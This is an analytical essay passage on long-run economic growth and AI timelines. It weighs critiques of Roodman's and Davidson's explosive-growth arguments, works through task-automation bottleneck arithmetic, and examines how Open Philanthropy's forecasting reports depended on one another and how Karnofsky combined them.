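The most thorough critique of the accelerating pattern was Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which came out three months after Roodman's report. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted a growth equation to the population data up to 1700, his range for *B* was about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, so the data before the industrial revolution are compatible with ordinary exponential growth.

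Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, even though any value above 0 leads to an explosion. Garfinkel accepted this, but the ancient data still don't show whether *B* is above 0, because his range includes many values that are above 0 as well as some that aren't.

Roodman had anticipated the problem of bad data. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. He also raised and lowered all the early figures together, which moved the projected date of the explosion by only three or four years. This test covers errors that make the early estimates all too high or all too low, but it does little to address the possibility that the shape of the curve comes from the assumptions of the people who made the estimates.

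The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the accelerating pattern in the comments on Garfinkel's essay. He calculated that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. The population estimates imply a factor of only about 40, so growth must have sped up before the industrial revolution. But he conceded that this depends on the figure for AD 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is much less obviously wrong. For the time being, he was inclined to accept Garfinkel's view of the data for that period.

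Growth has accelerated overall, and showing this doesn't require accurate ancient data. At 3% a year, an economy would grow from Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC to his figure for 2019 in about 360 years, so growth must have been much slower for most of that period. Because the data are poor, it is uncertain whether the acceleration was gradual. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky called the evidence a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with the accelerating pattern and said he was far from confident.

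### One process, several, or a single break?

If the acceleration was not gradual, it may have come in jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described history as three periods of exponential growth, each with its own fixed doubling time:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
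| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 |

This fits Hanson's data much better than a hyperbola does, with an average error of 1.7% compared with 10%. Christiano objected that it also has more adjustable numbers, so it ought to fit better.

Hanson's preferred version implied that the economy's doubling time fell by a factor of about 250 with farming and about 140 with industry, and that it was moving towards 6.3 years. A similar fall from 6.3 years would give an economy that doubles every one to two weeks. But this extrapolates from very few transitions, and it depends heavily on how the modes combine. A simpler version, with four modes, gave doubling times for the next one that ranged from less than three weeks to four years. When Hanson fitted both versions to data up to 1900, the simpler one also predicted the following century better. Growth since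 2000 counts against his preferred version too, because output took 19 years to double.

Garfinkel thought it at least as plausible that there was a single break around the industrial revolution. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles, could send news no faster than a horse or a ship, and had almost no organised research, so it would be surprising if one equation described both them and a modern economy. DeLong (2017), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”*, takes a similar view of the change since 1750, which made daily work almost unrecognisable. If so, steady modern growth need not be explained as a pause in a longer acceleration.

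Christiano asked why so many conditions would have changed at the same time unless growth itself was changing them. Garfinkel answered with the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, making it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. That explains why several changes came together in one country. But growth had already picked up between 1500 and 1800, before coal mattered much, which fits a gradual acceleration better. Garfinkel attributed that earlier rise partly to the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. The record since 1500 doesn't settle whether growth accelerated gradually.

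The choice between these histories affects the forecast less than one might expect. Garfinkel agreed that if growth has jumped twice, a simple outside view gives better than even odds that it will jump at least once more. Roodman put significant weight on the possibility that all the jumps are in the past. Davidson drew on the same uncertainty for what he called an "ignorance perspective", which holds that another increase in growth deserves some probability because growth has increased greatly before and nobody fully understands why.

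None of this shows when the next jump would come. If the chance of a jump is the same every year, two jumps in 10,000 years make another unlikely in the next few decades. Christiano preferred to count doublings of output instead of years. This makes another jump soon much more likely, because the economy now doubles in about 20 years instead of many centuries, but it also gives the recent decades of slow growth more weight as evidence against acceleration. His conclusion from history was only "maybe, maybe not". He thought this was enough to reject a confident forecast that the future will resemble the recent past, and that learning more would require looking at what is happening in technology.

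## Do bottlenecks and the data since 2021 undermine the growth argument?

Davidson argued in June 2021 that AI could revive the old loop between output and ideas if it could replace people in almost every job. More output would pay for more AI systems, which would have more ideas and so raise output further, and growth might then pass 30% a year. Several economists reviewed his drafts, and Open Philanthropy linked to their comments in an appendix. Most accepted that this could happen in a model but doubted that AI would ever do enough of the work, since a few essential tasks that still need people might hold back everything else.

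### Benjamin Jones's exchange with Davidson

Benjamin Jones made the fullest case for such bottlenecks. He had earlier written a paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, which Davidson had drawn on. Benjamin Jones praised the report for its balance and clarity and agreed that growth had accelerated a great deal since the 19th century. But he thought 30% growth very unlikely. He declined to give a probability.

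Jones first questioned the appeal to history. Davidson had reasoned that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, so another tenfold rise was possible. Jones replied that the ratio depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows. If growth was once 0.03%, the same reasoning would allow 300% growth in the future. The record firmly shows only a gain of about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument, but he kept some faith in it because an economist in 1600 could have wrongly dismissed 3% growth on the same grounds.

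Jones also calculated that growth of 30% a year would make people about 1,000 times richer within 25 years (the exact figure is closer to 700), whereas Americans today have only about 100 times the income needed to survive. Davidson answered that much early progress had gone into feeding more people rather than making them richer, and that ten years of 30% growth would bring roughly as much progress as the past century. Jones called this a fair point. He found a burst of perhaps a decade more plausible than sustained growth, which would multiply incomes by 250 billion over a century.

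Jones's main objection was that what an economy gets good at soon stops mattering much to its growth. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. But because food has become cheap, farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of per cent. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts towards whatever is hard to improve, such as mending a broken limb or crossing a city. Jones noted that self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

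Davidson thought the economy could grow a lot before such limits took hold. AIs could provide unlimited expert medical advice, teaching and business consulting without new roads or factories, and could guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. If everyone in the world spent $1 million a year, average income would rise about 100-fold. Jones replied that this was a different kind of growth. Poor countries already fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he saw no account of how AI would fix those problems. Davidson accepted that the research on AI and growth didn't address this, but thought a shortage of skilled people was also part of the problem.

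Jones said that if AI did half of all tasks at no cost, income per person would rise by only 50%, but Davidson calculated that it would rise fourfold.

### How much can the slowest task hold back?

Suppose ten workers on an assembly line each do one step that takes an hour, so the line produces one item an hour. If machines take over nine of the steps and do them instantly, output stays the same, because every item still waits for the tenth worker. But if the other nine workers learn the last step, the line produces ten items an hour. Even in this extreme case, where no step can make up for another, automating 90% of the work can raise output tenfold as long as workers can move to the step that remains.

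Most production is more flexible than that. A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis but no extra nurses would still treat more patients successfully. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is 0 for the assembly line. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and a task's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper. When σ is above 1, tasks are substitutes, and unlimited machine labour in some of them can raise output without limit.

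Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard formula to work out the effect. Let *f* be the share of tasks that people still do, and suppose machines supply *x* times as much of all the others. If the workers stay where they are, output is multiplied by

*(f + (1 − f) × x<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>*

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. For complements, ρ is negative, so *x*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as the machines produce more. Output can therefore never rise by more than a factor of *f*<sup>1/ρ</sup>. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/*f* times as much labour, and the limit is multiplied by 1/*f*.

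With 90% of tasks automated, *f* is 0.1. If σ is 1/2, ρ is −1. Output then rises tenfold if workers stay put and 100-fold if they move. The table gives the results for other values, along with the longest the rise could take with growth still averaging 30% a year.

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Workers stay put | Workers move | Longest transition at 30% a year, if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
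| 2/3 (weak complements) | 100 times | 1,000 times | 26 years |
| 1/2 | 10 times | 100 times | 18 years |
| 1/3 (strong complements) | 3.2 times | 32 times | 13 years |
| 1/6 | 1.6 times | 16 times | 11 years |
| 0 (assembly line) | no change | 10 times | 9 years |

These limits assume machines that produce an infinite amount, but most of the gain comes from the first improvements. If σ is 1/2 and workers stay in their current tasks, a tenfold increase in the output of the automated tasks multiplies total output by 5.3, a hundredfold increase multiplies it by 9.2, and no increase can multiply it by more than 10. This is Jones's point about corn and computers, that making something more abundant hardly helps once it is already abundant.

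The formula also explains Jones's disagreement with Davidson. Davidson used σ = 2/3 and assumed that displaced workers don't switch to other tasks, which gives a fourfold gain in output when half of tasks are free. Within this model, Jones's gain of only 50% requires the same assumption about workers and stronger complementarity between tasks, with σ at about 0.37. If displaced workers can switch, output at least doubles whatever the elasticity, because twice as many people are doing the remaining work.

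Neither of the two important numbers is well known. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. But those estimates come from an economy in which the relative supply of machines and people changed fairly gradually, and they may not apply between tasks when some tasks become almost free. Erdil and Besiroglu also admit that they have no good information about the share of tasks left to people. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that useful work may also include tasks nobody has thought to list.

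The gains in the table also happen only once. When 90% of tasks are free and people do the rest, growth falls back to the rate people can achieve in the last 10%. Such bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against permanent 30% growth, but a much weaker one against ten or twenty years of it.

### Would people want that much more?

Another economist who reviewed the report put the probability of explosive growth in world output at about zero, even if AI could replace people in all tasks. He put the probability of explosive growth in productivity at perhaps 20%. The difference comes from what people would do with their new wealth. If real wages doubled every seven years, a worker could retire at 35 or work 15 hours a week, and output might not rise at all. People would also shift their spending to things they value partly because they are slow to make, like a hand-sewn suit or a long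 restaurant meal, instead of buying many more refrigerators as those got cheaper.

Davidson pointed out that most of the world is still far from having enough, and the reviewer agreed that this might delay the effect for a long time. The reviewer also accepted that health might be an exception, because people always want more of it. Demand for longer lives could justify building vast numbers of AI researchers even after people had enough of other services, such as butlers.

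A third reviewer estimated how long this could go on. He assumed that nobody could consume more than $4 billion a year, roughly the annual growth in Bill Gates's fortune. Starting from an average income of about $23,000, 30% growth would bring everyone in the world to that level in about 46 years, compared with more than 600 years at 2%. He thought explosive growth was conceivable for a few decades but didn't see what would drive it after that. The calculation is deliberately rough, but it suggests that explosive growth could last for decades before satisfied wants ended it. The argument about working less is harder to answer, unless machines have replaced people so fully that working hours no longer affect output.

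Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, raised a different problem with using output as the measure. Output statistics count goods that people consume or invest in, so they treat the energy and maintenance an AI system uses only as costs of making something else. He imagined people on one island selling oil to AI systems on another, whose technology improves enormously every year. The people enjoy some wonderful services but pay ever more for energy, and their measured output rises only modestly. One of his central scenarios was an AI take-off alongside relative stagnation in the human economy. If he is right, a forecast of explosive growth could prove wrong even if AI transformed the world.

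### Rules, land and slow experiments

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth. The first is a feedback loop in which more output leads to more ideas, which raise output further. Using estimates of how much harder ideas are becoming to find, they calculate that growth would accelerate even if doubling all workers and machines raised output by only about 60%. The second is that AI workers could multiply quickly even without new ideas, and the third is the one-off gain from automating most tasks.

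The second argument depends on Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and 2023 hardware prices, the estimated cost of computing power for one AI worker is about $15,000. If such a worker were as productive as an average American, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year. But if the brain needs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, the cost rises to about $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Cheaper chips would eventually solve this, but the calculation also leaves out robots.

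They then consider nine objections and estimate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. They call five of them "unlikely" to do so, which they define as a probability of 10–33%:

- **Regulation:** governments restrict the training or use of AI.
- **Scarce inputs:** land, energy or physical capital can't expand fast enough.
- **Slow automation:** the last tasks take decades longer than the first.
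- **Unreliable AI:** people must supervise systems that they can't trust.
- **Measurement:** official statistics miss much of the growth.

They put the other four objections at 1–10%: that research turns out to be harder than expected, that people insist on being served by humans, that earlier inventions didn't speed up growth, and that physics limits growth.

On regulation, they point to England, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints from the 1780s onwards, and by the 1840s Parliament had given up on the bans. They expect the rewards from AI to be too large for any restriction to last several decades worldwide.

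That example concerns a ban on exports, but the more common obstacles are ordinary domestic rules. The post *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* bases its case on industries that computers and the internet failed to transform. The cost of clinical trials, for instance, has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry. If AI designs drugs faster but every drug must still go through such trials, patients will benefit little. Jones expected doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist being replaced. Davidson agreed that this could cause significant delay, but argued that if one region allowed full automation, it would soon outgrow the others, which would then copy it or fall behind.

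In theory, physical inputs leave a good deal of room for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only 1.5% of habitable land. They think output could therefore grow 100-fold even without more efficient technology. It is less clear how fast anyone could build. China has managed about 10% growth for long periods and about 15% in its best years, so explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at roughly twice the best pace on record. AI might help with construction, but no country has come close to testing this.

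Experiments may be harder to speed up than construction. Jones gave the example of an AI system that needs a bigger particle collider to choose between its theories. The collider would take many years to build, however clever the system was. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, counted an unexpected bottleneck in experiments or raw materials among the strongest objections to his view.

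Slow adoption could also spread out the gains. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years is only about 12% growth a year, and the same rise would have to happen within 35 years to average 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation could take as long as 80 years once AI starts to affect growth noticeably, because computing power and algorithms improve so fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how quickly its effects arrive will depend on changes in people and organisations. Davidson illustrated how large a change he had in mind with the example of electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 to bring to their factories and homes and would have taken seven years with growth ten times as fast.

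Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that a probability below 20% is unreasonably low. This depends on how correlated the objections are. If all nine were independent, and the first five each had a 20% chance of preventing explosive growth and the other four a 5% chance each, the chance that none of them prevented it would be only 27%. They think the objections tend to succeed or fail together, since very capable AI would help overcome many obstacles at once. That is reasonable for engineering problems, but less so for laws and for what people want to buy.

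Their estimate is higher than those of most of the economists who commented on Davidson's report. It is not fully independent of his work, because Open Philanthropy funded the review and Davidson gave feedback on it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes both studies as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

### What newer models add

Economists have since built models in which AI can automate both production and research. Trammell and Korinek's overview, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023; published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026), finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research too would speed this up, but automating research alone might not be enough.

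Davidson included similar results in an appendix, for an economy with a fixed number of people:

| Can machines fully substitute for people? | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| In neither production nor research | Growth slows towards zero |
| In production only | Growth accelerates if land and other fixed resources don't matter, and slows if they do |
| In research only | Growth accelerates if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly |
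| In both | Growth accelerates under a weaker version of that condition |

The first row matters because it comes from the leading proponent of the growth argument. In his own equations, the need for complementary human labour eventually limits growth, however good the machines get.

The most recent papers disagree about whether bottlenecks must prevent explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026) allow AI to automate the production of goods and ideas, but set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, so human labour, which improves slowly, limits growth. Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to the steps of a research project, and Jones (2026) to what he calls "weak links". Davidson and colleagues (2026), however, find that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

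The assembly-line arithmetic shows how both sides can be right. If σ is 1/2 and workers can move between tasks, output is proportional to 1/*f*<sup>2</sup>, so it quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves. Growth of 30% a year requires that share to shrink by about 12% a year, or halve roughly every five years. If the share stops falling at 10%, or even at 1%, explosive growth ends. The two sides therefore differ mainly about whether automation will keep taking over the last few tasks, and any answer to that question in a growth model is an assumption.

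### What the record since 2021 can test

Economic growth from 2022 to 2024 did not look like the start of an explosion. World output grew by between 3% and 4% a year, and American output by between 2% and 3%. American workers' output per hour rose faster in 2023 and 2024 than it typically had in the 2010s, but at a normal pace for the period since the Second World War.

The data since 2021 do count further against Roodman's model, whose median forecast for 2020 was 7.1% growth, according to Davidson. They also fit a pattern that the sceptic in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* pointed out. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, yet American growth stayed at around 2% a year throughout. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that none of those inventions could replace labour in general, which is the one major input that people can't increase by investing more.

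The growth figures say much less about Davidson's claim, because he was describing an economy in which AI does nearly everything. Suppose machines take over one more percentage point of today's tasks every year and do them for free, with σ at 1/2 and workers who move. Growth from automation alone would then be:

| Tasks already automated | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
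| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 92% | 31% |
| 95% | 56% |

When half the tasks have been automated, growth from this source is still only 4%, and it doesn't pass 30% until people do just 8% of the original tasks. Growth speeds up because each newly automated task is a larger share of the tasks people still do. Both Davidson and his critics would thus expect ordinary growth in the 2020s, so it can't settle which of them is right about the last 10% of tasks. Sceptics also have a reason to wait, since in the same table an economy could be half automated without unusual growth.

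Automation is much further along in AI companies' own research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

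These figures show rapid progress on one step in Davidson's loop, the step from more AI systems to more ideas. They also show the unevenness that worries his critics. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If AI could do 26% of research tasks in unlimited quantity, the formula with σ at 1/2 would give about 1.8 times as much research, which is a large gain for a laboratory but not an explosion. This estimate assumes that researchers move to the remaining tasks and that experiments don't have to wait for more computing power.

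AI research is also a small and unusual part of the economy. Its materials are mostly digital, its experiments can run day and night, and the companies making the new tools are the ones that would have to adopt them. A laboratory could automate nearly all its research while hospitals, farms and building sites changed little. Korinek suggested looking for signs that technology was steadily becoming a better substitute for labour across the whole economy. When he reviewed Davidson's draft, he could find no clear sign of this in data from the past two centuries.

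## Were the reports independent of one another, and how were they combined?

By the summer of 2021, Open Philanthropy's staff had estimates based on the brain, the history of AI research and the growth of the world economy. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2052, and Roodman's for an economic explosion was 2047. Such agreement is strong evidence when people have worked separately from different information. Some of the reports were produced that way, but others used the same numbers, and the analysts commented on one another's drafts.

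### What each report took from the others

| Report | Taken from colleagues' reports | Main evidence of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, June 2020 | None of their figures | World population and output since 10,000 BC |
| Carlsmith, September 2020 | None of their figures | Neuroscience and conversations with experts |
| Cotra, 2020 draft | Carlsmith's estimate for the brain | Scaling laws, the price of computation, the cost of training runs |
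| Davidson, March 2021 | Carlsmith's estimate, and Cotra's figure for evolution and her forecasts of prices and spending | The history of AI and other research fields |
| Davidson, June 2021 | Much of Roodman's analysis | Economists' models of growth |

Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is used in several places, but an error in it would distort the forecasts less than that suggests. If the right figure were 10<sup>16</sup>, training a model in Cotra's horizon hypotheses would take at least ten times as much computation, and up to 100 times as much if the number of training examples grew in proportion to the size of the model. With affordable computation growing 2.5-fold a year, this would delay Cotra's date by two and a half to five years. In Davidson's prior, the evolution method would start counting at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>21</sup> and so include fewer failures.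 Its conservative forecast for 2036 would rise from 13% to 14%. The same error would therefore make Cotra's date too early and Davidson's forecast too low.

Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending are a bigger worry. If companies spend more than she expected, transformative AI arrives earlier in her model, and Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 goes up. A mistake about spending would push both forecasts the same way, so it would not show up as a disagreement between them.

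The reports also shared contributors. In his acknowledgements, Davidson credits Nick Beckstead, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, with prompting and guiding the work on the prior. He also thanks Cotra, Carlsmith and Roodman, who wrote the other reports, for comments, along with Karnofsky, whose 2016 estimate he was checking.

Karnofsky reported in *AI Timelines* in September 2021 that outside experts had also reviewed most of the work. Machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's draft, neuroscientists reviewed Carlsmith's report, economists reviewed Davidson's growth report, and academics who study probability reviewed Davidson's prior. Open Philanthropy published most of these reviews. Carlsmith's report came before Open Philanthropy had a process for publishing reviews, so it published notes from more than 20 conversations with experts instead. Nobody had formally reviewed Roodman's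 report, though the economists saw much of its analysis in Davidson's. Karnofsky acknowledged that some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but he didn't think any of them had found a conflict with a clear expert consensus.

These reviews guard against mistakes within a discipline. A neuroscientist, for example, can tell whether Carlsmith has misread the evidence on neurons. But each group of specialists reviewed only one report, and no group's task included judging whether the reports amounted to several pieces of evidence or only one or two.

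### How much is agreement worth?

Suppose four analysts each estimate when AGI will arrive, and each is typically wrong by 20 years. If their errors are unrelated, some will be too early and others too late, and the average of the four will typically be wrong by only 10 years. If they rely on the same data, their errors will tend to go the same way. The typical error of the average is then

*e × √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n)*

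where *e* is the typical error of one analyst, *n* is the number of analysts and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If *r* is 0.5, the average of four estimates is typically wrong by about 16 years, and no number of extra analysts can bring that below 14.

Nobody has measured *r* for these reports. It must be fairly high between Cotra's draft and the computation methods in Davidson's prior, because those methods use her forecasts. It should be much lower for Davidson's calendar-year prior and Roodman's long-run growth data, which don't involve neurons or chips.

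Roodman's 2047 and Cotra's 2052 are therefore separate estimates, but their closeness means little, because Roodman's date moves to 2175 if he uses population instead of output. The calendar-year prior is more robust, but it gives only a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's overall figure of 8% relies partly on two borrowed methods based on biology, and would be roughly 5% without them.

Reports that use separate data can still rest on judgements that aren't independent. Davidson had to judge how likely a serious research field is to reach its central goal within a century, and he did so among colleagues who had been thinking about AI timelines for years.

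### Why 2036?

Davidson chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's. There is a good case for this choice, because Karnofsky had put a number and a date on a belief that was guiding the organisation's priorities, and a test of that claim should use the same date. Using Karnofsky's date also kept Davidson from choosing a year afterwards to suit his result.

The danger is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already heard. Davidson knew that readers would compare his result with 10%, and his method meant that this figure could have influenced him. He wrote that he sometimes narrowed down the inputs by considering what probability of AGI by a given year seemed reasonable to him, looking for a balance between the inputs and the result. If 10% by 2036 already seemed reasonable, he would have been less likely to question inputs that gave a similar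 probability.

He doesn't seem to have been aiming for 10%, though. He rejected Laplace's rule, which gave 20%, and his own simplest version gave only 4%. He also published a range of 1% to 18% and an online tool that lets readers try their own inputs. On balance, the date seems a fair choice. The test's weakness is that the range is wide enough to include both the 10% that Karnofsky believed and the 1% that he had been highly confident of exceeding, so it could hardly have proved him wrong.

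Apart from anchoring, choosing 2036 emphasized the date for which the prior's probability is closest to Karnofsky's.

### How Karnofsky combined the reports

Karnofsky brought the reports together in a series of posts in 2021. The series argued that this could be the most important century in history, because AI might automate all the human work needed to advance science and technology. The table compares his probabilities with the evidence he cited:

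| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's prior (range in brackets) | 8% (1–18%) | 13% (3–25%) | 20% (5–35%) |
| Cotra's method, as Karnofsky summarised it | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | Over 10% | About 50% | About 67% |

Karnofsky's estimate for 2036 is close to the prior's, but his estimate for 2060 is almost four times the prior's and twice the top of Davidson's range. The prior and Cotra's model already differ for 2050, with the prior giving about 11% and the model 47%.

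The difference is clearest for the years after 2036. If AGI has not arrived by then, Davidson's prior gives it about a 5% chance of arriving by 2060, while Karnofsky's numbers imply about 44% for transformative AI over the same period. The prior treats those years mostly as more years of failure, but Cotra expected that developers would become able to afford the amounts of computation she thought most likely to be enough during that time.

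In a companion post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky explained why he didn't let the prior lower his estimate. He asked how strong the evidence for a forecast like his would have to be, which he called the burden of proof. He suggested that people who find a claim "too wild" usually have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, most start-ups don't become the next Google, so the claim that a particular one will starts with a low probability, and the evidence has to be strong enough to overcome it.

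He began with the starting probability that had bothered him most, the chance that any particular century is the most important. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, so if the future is as long as the past, that chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. It is far lower if civilisation lasts for billions of years. He was defending a chance of 15–30% for this century. He argued that if people ever spread through the galaxy, they would probably begin within the next 1,000 centuries, which raises the starting probability to about 1 in 1,000. By that measure, his estimate was still about 100 times too high.

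He thought the gap was narrower because several facts made this century unusual. The world economy had grown more in the past 200 years than in all of earlier history, and serious attempts to build AI had begun only in the 1950s. He used Davidson's prior to support the second point. Its probabilities were lower than his own "but not much lower", so he concluded that the burden of proof was not enormous.

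He responded to two more objections in a similar way. The first was that the economy doesn't change that fast, and he pointed to the long-run acceleration in Roodman's data, although he admitted that recent steady growth made him doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. The second was that experts had been promising human-level AI for decades, and he cited another Open Philanthropy study, which found that most of that optimism dated from 1956 to 1973.

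"Not much lower" is fair for 2036 but generous for the later dates. One way to check is to ask how strong the evidence must be to get from the prior to Karnofsky's figure. For 2036, it needs to be only 1.3 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't, or about twice as likely if the prior is 5% and leaves out the numbers borrowed from Cotra and Carlsmith. For 2060 it needs to be nearly 7 times as likely, and for 2100 it needs to be 8 times. Karnofsky was right that this is nothing like the burden on someone who starts from 1 in 1,000. It is still a substantial amount of evidence, and it had to come from somewhere. (The gap is a little smaller than it looks, as he noted, because transformative AI might arrive without AGI.)

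Karnofsky's forecast came from Cotra's method and the survey, which he listed as probability estimates. He listed the prior and the growth reports separately, as bearing on the burden of proof. He used the prior to decide whether a detailed forecast was worth considering, and the detailed forecasts to set his probabilities. He gave no formula for combining them, but his figures are close to Cotra's and even closer to the survey's. If he had given Cotra's method and the prior equal weight, his probability for 2100 would have been 50% instead of about 67%.

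It is reasonable to give the detailed evidence more weight than the prior, because a prior is only a starting point, but this evidence was not very solid. Cotra's median depends mostly on intuitive weights for the different hypotheses. The survey was the only source in the top part of Karnofsky's table that didn't come from Open Philanthropy, and he doubted that the respondents had thought hard about the question. He said that relying only on AI researchers to forecast AI would be like relying on oil companies to forecast climate change. Some respondents had also given much later dates in answer to a slightly different wording of the question. An evidence ratio of 7 or 8 seems high for these two sources, but not absurd.

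Karnofsky agreed that the discussion of these ideas was too small, homogeneous and insular. But he didn't think people should wait for a mature field of experts, because one might take decades to develop and the time for action might be short. He also hoped that publicity would attract better critics. At least one group responded with a critique, *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, which examines both his claims and how he communicated them.

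### A model that left the prior out

Davidson's next large report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), had little in common with his prior. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by how much people earned from them in 2020.

He first estimated how much additional effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) training the more capable AI would take. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence was thin. For instance, training GPT-3 had taken about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough.

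He then worked out how fast developers would cover that distance:

- **People alone, in a simple model:** effective compute for the largest training run grows about threefold a year, so the transition takes about 8 years.
- **People alone, with more realistic delays:** about 12 years.
- **With help from AI:** about 5 years, because partly capable systems speed up research on chips and algorithms and also make the economy richer, which pays for larger training runs.
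- **With uncertain inputs:** a median of about 3 years across 10,000 simulations.

The help from AI also brought the date forward. Davidson's median year for full automation of cognitive work was 2043, while Cotra's method gave 2053 under the same assumptions about how much computation AGI requires. His model combined Cotra's estimates with the kind of growth economics he had used in June 2021. His full analysis, the *Takeoff speeds report*, also uses Carlsmith's figure for the brain's computation to estimate that enough computing power to match one person would cost about $10 an hour.

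Davidson's earlier date is not independent of Cotra's forecast, because the training requirement he used came mainly from her. His growth model changed how quickly developers would reach that requirement. When he lowered the typical requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>31</sup>, the median moved from 2043 to late 2033.

The semi-informative prior was not one of the takeoff model's inputs. Davidson instead accounted for the lack of AGI so far by drawing new values for the inputs other than the training requirement whenever a simulation implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. This relies on knowing what AI can do now, which the person in isolation doesn't know. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), an engineer who worked on the model recalls that the basic version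 existed as a spreadsheet by December 2021, nine months after Davidson published the prior.

In an online discussion of Davidson's takeoff model, one commenter nevertheless thought that Open Philanthropy and other funders were "far overweighting" the prior and treating Cotra's weights as better justified than they were. The commenter estimated that these funders expected AGI to take two to three times as long as the median safety researcher did. The commenter also thought the prior had already failed, because the same reasoning would not have predicted AI that could pass the Turing test so soon.

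The commenter called this a very crude picture of how funders think and had no direct evidence for it. Karnofsky's figures and the takeoff model count against it, since neither gives the prior much influence. The argument about the Turing test is also weaker than it sounds, because imitating a person in conversation is a less ambitious goal than AGI and should start with a higher probability, and one early success is only slight evidence about the method. The claim that funders had longer timelines is more plausible and fits some figures that Open Philanthropy released in 2023.

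### Paying for outside criticism

Those figures come from the AI Worldviews Contest, a competition for essays that might change the organisation's mind. When it first announced the contest, Open Philanthropy (2022) said it wanted to "continually test our arguments about AI". The idea came from a similar competition run by the Future Fund, another grantmaker, which had since closed.

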